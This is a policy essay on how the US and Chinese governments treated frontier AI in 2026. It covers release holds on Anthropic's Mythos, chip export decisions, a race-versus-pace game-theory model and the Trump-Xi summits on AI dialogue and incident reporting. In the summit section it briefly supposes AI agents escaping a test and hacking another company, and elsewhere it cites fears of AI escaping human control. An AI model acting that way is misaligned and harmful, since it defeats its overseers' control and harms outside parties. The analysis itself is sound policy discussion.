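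American officials took Anthropic's best products off the market for 19 days, a month after approving nearly 880,000 chips for its Chinese competitors and other companies. This is the best evidence that they see more in AI than sales. They also asked OpenAI to hold back, so a wish to punish Anthropic again over its quarrel with the Pentagon wouldn't fully explain the policy. ChinaTalk attributes it to alarm at what Mythos could do in a cyberattack.

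The government probably feared hacking in particular. A government can treat a model as a dangerous hacking tool without expecting superintelligence or a decisive advantage, just as it controls missiles without expecting any one of them to give it lasting dominance. The policy also contradicts Trump's claim in September that existing law was a sufficient guardrail, since his officials were already vetting models before release. Outsiders can't judge how thorough that vetting is. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) says officials were still keeping the details secret in early November.

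In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency had also asked them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

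If the report is right, the NSA wanted American companies to stop the kind of research in which they lead the world. The agency evidently thinks AI can already find things that affect national security. But an agency that breaks codes would want to control such discoveries even if mathematicians had made them, so the request is weak evidence of what it expects from AI in general. Still, officials were asking for a slowdown in this research, though they have refused to consider one for AI as a whole.

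### What Beijing buys, funds and permits

China's reluctance to buy American chips is better evidence of what its leaders think than most of their speeches, because China gives up useful computing power by refusing them. Premier Li Qiang has named American chip controls as the greatest constraint on Chinese AI. Yet officials blocked the H20 in 2025, and in January 2026 David Sacks said China was also "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. The $2.4 billion of sales that autumn shows that some H200-type chips got through, so Beijing discouraged purchases without ending them.

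ChinaTalk editor Jordan Schneider argues in *Kimi and Xi* that Chinese policy documents treat AI as a normal technology. Leaders who expect AI to develop over decades can tell Alibaba and ByteDance to put up with worse chips while Chinese factories catch up, as China has done in other industries. If they expected superintelligence within two years, they would have taken every H200 on offer.

But Beijing may have had other motives for refusing the H200. Washington has banned, allowed, taxed and restricted the same company's chips, which gives Beijing good reason not to rely on them, whatever it expects from AI. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that Beijing might also refuse the H200 in the hope of being offered Blackwell. And refusing did less harm than it appeared to as long as Chinese companies could rent American chips in Southeast Asia or buy smuggled ones.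 November's rule makes the choice harder. If Beijing now encourages companies to buy H200s, it will have decided that it can't wait for Huawei's chips.

State funding also suggests that China's government considers AI important but isn't staking everything on it. The Bank of China's promised funding per year is about 4% of what the four American companies planned to invest in 2026, and the state supplied little of DeepSeek's first outside funding round. But Washington also leaves most of the investment to private companies, and a government that can rely on private investors doesn't need to fund everything it wants.

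China regulated AI models before the United States did, but mainly for political reasons. Companies must register models that could influence public opinion. Regulators check these models for politically unacceptable answers but don't seem to test whether they can help with hacking or biological weapons. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 without any sign of close scrutiny, as Zhipu had earlier with GLM 5.2. The ChinaTalk writer Irene Zhang doubts that officials are as ignorant as the formal rules imply, because the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, probably keeps in close touch with the companies. Her colleague Lily Ottinger, who has talked to Chinese researchers, thinks they will make their models only as safe as the law requires.

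Beijing's conduct departs most from Xi's demand that AI remain "always under human control" in its handling of model releases. The Trump administration mocks fears about AI, but it has held back more models on safety grounds than the Chinese government is known to have. The simplest explanation is that no Chinese model had yet frightened officials the way Mythos frightened the White House.

Beijing may tighten its policy. On July 7, ten days before Xi praised open-source technology in Shanghai, Reuters reported that regulators were thinking of barring the most powerful future models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. Schneider thinks Beijing would impose such restrictions if a Chinese company built a true equivalent of Mythos. Open models bring China goodwill and foreign customers, but those benefits are spread widely, whereas the security services would see a powerful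 hacking tool in their enemies' hands. He puts the chance of a staged release, with ministries and trusted companies getting such a model first, at 65%. Zhang thinks the state would more likely keep it secret.

Chinese officials may also use AI they don't talk about. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told government agencies not to put secrets into models that lacked clearance to handle them. Zhang infers that some models have such clearance. That would be normal for any large government and isn't evidence of a secret AGI project, but it is a reminder that Beijing's support for open models covers only those it has chosen to leave open.

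### Words and conduct compared

| Group | Stated belief | Conduct that fits | Conduct that doesn't | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI companies | AI could soon decide who holds power, and might escape control | Huge investment and borrowing; limited release of Mythos; Anthropic's refusal of two military uses | They keep training stronger models, with delays of only weeks | Demand for AI justifies the spending; each expects rivals to continue if it stops |
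| American politicians | America must win, and losing could be catastrophic | The remote-access rule; the June withdrawal of two models; the NSA's reported request | H200 licences for companies with military ties; months of delay over Megaspeed; no law from Congress to stop the sales | Need for rare earths and a trade truce; lobbying by Nvidia; disagreement among officials |
| Chinese leadership | AI is a strategic technology for development and must stay under human control | Reluctance to depend on Nvidia; money spread across many industries; support for open models | Little known testing of models for dangerous abilities; possible limits on foreign access despite Xi's praise of openness | Distrust of American suppliers; access to chips abroad; no Chinese model as alarming as Mythos so far |

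## How each side reads the other, and what the 2026 summits showed

Before slowing down, either government would have to guess how the other would respond. Many Americans assume China would race ahead, while many Chinese commentators assume an American proposal to slow down is a way to hold China back.

### "We can't slow down unless China does"

The journalist Derek Thompson often hears the same argument when he talks to people about AI safety:

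1. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. So America can't.

Thompson complains that brilliant people in the industry say "I'm not a China expert, but…" and then rely on the third step anyway. The argument is also bleaker than it sounds, because anyone who accepts all four steps accepts the first, and so expects America to keep building something it may not be able to control.

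Company leaders accept parts of it. Amodei has said the "toughest dilemma" in his plan is what to do if China doesn't slow down too. Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That wording leaves open whether competitive pressure from China could justify it.

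There is good evidence that China wouldn't slow down on its own. Its regulators don't seem to test models for dangerous abilities, and even the Party article that warned of threats to human survival proposed no limits on training. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and use the results.

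The first official talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024, also went badly. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries' experts, reports that the Americans wanted to discuss the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions. Some Americans complained afterwards that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who didn't seriously discuss the risks of frontier models.

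But the third step predicts China's answer to a proposal that Washington isn't known to have made. The Trump administration has suggested ways for the two countries to warn each other about incidents, not joint limits on development. Beijing has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which shows that it will accept slower progress for some purposes, but not that it would do so for safety.

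The second step is also exaggerated. In spring 2026, according to Geopolitechs, an American government centre put DeepSeek's latest model about eight months behind the best American ones, and the research group Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at about seven months. Kimi K3 has probably narrowed the gap since then, but even a lead of a few months would allow a delay of several weeks. If Chinese companies depend on copying American models, as Anthropic says, their progress would also slow when American companies slowed down. They would still catch up during the delay, though, and might then take the lead. The argument is therefore a better reason not to stop for years than not to slow down at all.

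### The containment reading

In September 2026 American politicians and executives argued publicly about whether to slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, while Amodei wanted companies to slow down. Chinese experts told the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, that both sides wanted to contain China, in an article reprinted in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said officials wanted to preserve American technological hegemony, while companies wanted to stop competitors from closing the gap. He predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

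Amodei gave them some grounds for suspicion. In his essay calling for slower development, he also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation. Four months earlier, Anthropic had urged Washington to "lock in" an American lead. To Beijing, the slowdown he proposed can look like a pause that would preserve America's lead.

Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers think Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when America's lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. In 2024, after the talks in Geneva, Washington left China out of a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The newsletter also explains why Washington would want China to review Chinese models before release. If only American models were reviewed, Chinese companies would catch up. Washington also has a security motive, because terrorists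 could get from China the capabilities that America had restricted.

The containment reading has trouble explaining why anyone would try to contain China by slowing down American companies, when racing ahead while restricting chips would work better. It also can't explain why Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, or why Evan Hubinger said that his own company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Ma's prediction has already partly failed, since Anthropic has delayed training its next model. If acceleration and delay both count as containment, it is hard to imagine an American policy that would not count as containment.

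The experts the *Global Times* quoted specialise in telecoms and trade. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, takes the danger more seriously. In Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), she lists loss of control among the risks that no country can manage alone, and calls for talks on safety standards, risk evaluation and crisis communication. Her claim that America treats AI as a strategic asset while China treats it as a public good still flatters Beijing. But now that a leading Party journal has warned that AI could break free of human constraints, Chinese officials can't easily dismiss the same warning from Americans as a pretext.

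Amodei sincerely wants AI to be safe and America to stay ahead, and he says both openly. A Chinese official could believe him on both points and still reject his plan.

### When does it pay to race?

A simple game shows how much each government's choice depends on the danger it sees. Suppose two countries can each race or pace themselves. If both pace, each gets 0. In a race that ends safely, the winner gets +10 and the loser −10. But if either country races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both lose 100.

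A country that races while its rival paces will win unless there is a disaster, so its expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, and its rival's is −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gains and losses cancel out and each has an expected payoff of −100*p*.

| Your country | The rival | Your result if *p* = 5% | Your result if *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
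| Races | Paces | +4.5 | −1 |
| Paces | Paces | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | −5 | −10 |
| Paces | Races | −14.5 | −19 |

At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does. It gives +4.5 instead of 0 if the rival paces, and −5 instead of −14.5 if the rival races. So both countries race and get −5, although both would have preferred 0, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down wouldn't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise. They would need a way to detect and punish cheating.

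At 10%, a country that races against a pacing rival gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by pacing. Neither country gains by cheating, so an agreement to pace can last without punishment. But racing is still better if the rival races, so each country has to trust the other to pace. Cheating stops being an advantage when 10(1 − *p*) equals 100*p*, at a probability of one in eleven, or about 9%.

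Just above that threshold, restraint takes a lot of trust. A country should pace only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than (1 − *p*)/10*p*. That minimum is 90% when the risk of disaster is 10%, but only 40% when the risk is 20%, so the two governments need less trust in each other when a race looks more dangerous.

Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. That would put him above the threshold, though he wasn't estimating the risk of a race in particular. David Sacks, who calls the AI panic a hoax, is presumably far below it. If one government thinks like Sacks, it will race, and the other should then race too, however frightened it is. Avoiding a race therefore requires both governments to be worried and each to know that the other is.

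The payoffs are invented, and changing them moves the threshold. If winning brings lasting domination, worth +50 to the winner and −50 to the loser, racing is the better choice until the risk of disaster reaches one in three. So people who believe that winning brings a decisive strategic advantage will accept much more danger to get it.

On the containment reading, a joint pause would freeze China in second place, so in the game it might be worth −5 to Beijing instead of 0. China would then prefer to race while America paced, unless it put the risk of disaster at nearly 14% or higher. An agreement that let China catch up in some respects, perhaps by relaxing chip controls, would lower that threshold but also make the pause less attractive to Washington.

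### Critics of the race story

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, though he doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, thinks Washington has chosen the wrong game.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that the race has no finish line because AI improves continuously and rivals copy each advance, just as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. He also doubts that chip controls preserve America's lead, which he thinks shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls.

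Armies are slow to adopt new models. Graylin says the Pentagon can take over a year to approve a model for classified work, and cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude for operations in Iran. He writes that America's advantage might disappear within weeks or months unless it launched a surprise attack with an untested system.

He then objects that the prisoner's dilemma has one round and no communication, whereas Washington and Beijing deal with each other constantly. In repeated games, players can do well by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. He prefers the stag hunt, in which two hunters can either catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, which America is chasing alone, while China catches hares by using AI in factories and hospitals. He wants both countries to concentrate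 on hares for now and hunt the stag together once they understand the risks better.

Graylin is right that the game can change, and the worked example becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 9%. But his analogy has an important flaw, because a lone hunter can't catch the stag, whereas an American company might well build superintelligence without Chinese help. The analogy works better if the stag is *safe* superintelligence, which might require both countries to hold back.

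Copying the other player's last move also works only if each side can see what the other did and there will be another round. Training runs are easy to hide, and Geopolitechs explains why inspections would be hard to arrange. Inspectors might need access to a model's data, code and weights to confirm that each side was keeping its promises, and China would probably regard that access as an opening for spies. There might not be another round after a decisive victory or a runaway AI. Graylin doubts that there will be a decisive victory but accepts that both countries want to avoid a runaway AI.

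His estimate of the gap is also disputed, since the American government centre and Epoch AI put it at seven or eight months around the time he was writing. Even if the gap shrank while the controls were tightening, it might have shrunk faster without them. He was also writing months before METR's study of Anthropic, which gives some reason to think future leads could last longer.

Other critics worry more about what fear could make governments do than about who is ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by one of Graylin's co-authors, argues that a government might attack its rival's data centres if it believed the rival was close to AGI. It adds that Beijing might even move against Taiwan, where American companies get their most advanced chips. The essay also cites Amodei himself, who warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect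 storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

Supporters of chip controls can answer that falling behind would be dangerous too. They can also question the essay's claim that the companies building China's most advanced AI have little or no connection to its military, because the Pentagon has linked several of those companies to the military.

In Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and China's progress then convinces Washington that it needs more restrictions. This can happen even if neither country wants it. Paraná's account is fairer than one might expect from a Chinese state magazine, because it accepts that the rivalry is real and blames neither side alone. But it leaves out the hardest part, which is deciding which government should take the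 first risk.

### Three meetings

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

**Beijing, May 13–15.** Geopolitechs attributes AI's return to the agenda partly to alarm at Anthropic's Mythos. Before the summit, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two countries might discuss models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source tools. The two countries had little trust in each other. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

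The leaders agreed to start official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said so first, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it the following week, as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports.

They also promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said this relationship would be based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had added "respect" before those two words. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained that respect includes accepting each other's political system and that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". By his definition, an American attempt to win the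 AI race permanently would be unfair, though he wasn't speaking about AI in particular.

At their summit in Washington on September 23–25, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the Chinese one. The two match closely, but the Chinese text leaves out Trump's new name for the technology. Xinhua adds that the two armed forces will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

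Neither government said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what each would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that at talks before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts might cover criminals using a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, but they might not cover OpenAI's agents escaping from a test and hacking another American company, although knowing about that kind of accident would help both governments judge how dangerous a race is. Each government also has a reason to keep quiet about its own accidents, since reporting them could embarrass its companies and reveal what their models can do.

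The two sides want different things from the dialogue. Kratsios insisted that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while Beijing wants the United Nations to have a large role. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese analysts are wary of exclusive deals with Washington because these could make it harder for China to speak for developing countries. They also fear that Congress or a later president would abandon any agreement.

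According to Beijing Review, Trump and Xi also said that their countries should use their strengths rather than guard against each other, though American export controls exist to guard against China. Analysts told CBS News that the summit brought no major breakthrough but that its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have stressed AI's value in global competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

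The two accounts differed most after the Shenzhen meeting on November 19. Trump said the leaders had agreed that some guardrails were needed. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) quotes the phrase as "joint guardrails", while *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) has "minimum guardrails". Joint guardrails would be rules that the two countries share, whereas each country could set its own minimum guardrails. Trump gave no details that would show which he meant.

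The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it doesn't mention guardrails.

The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip. The Chinese account doesn't mention the agreement either, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) says it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither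 side has explained how it would work.

Bessent described it in two ways. He spoke of involving people in *any* military decision, which would rule out drones that choose their own targets. But he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a general to order an attack and then let the drones pick their targets. The weaker version fits American policy better, because in February the Pentagon had refused to let Anthropic keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons.

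Xi and President Biden set a more formal precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments put it in writing. The new understanding would cover far more weapons, but China hasn't publicly confirmed it.

None of the three meetings produced a limit on how fast either country develops AI, and neither leader gave up anything valuable. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent saw no conflict between the controls and the talks, and said staying ahead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials who already suspected the United States of trying to contain China had little reason to change their minds.

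Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments published the same definition of an incident, or the same sentence about military AI, each would at least have shared wording to cite when accusing the other of a violation.
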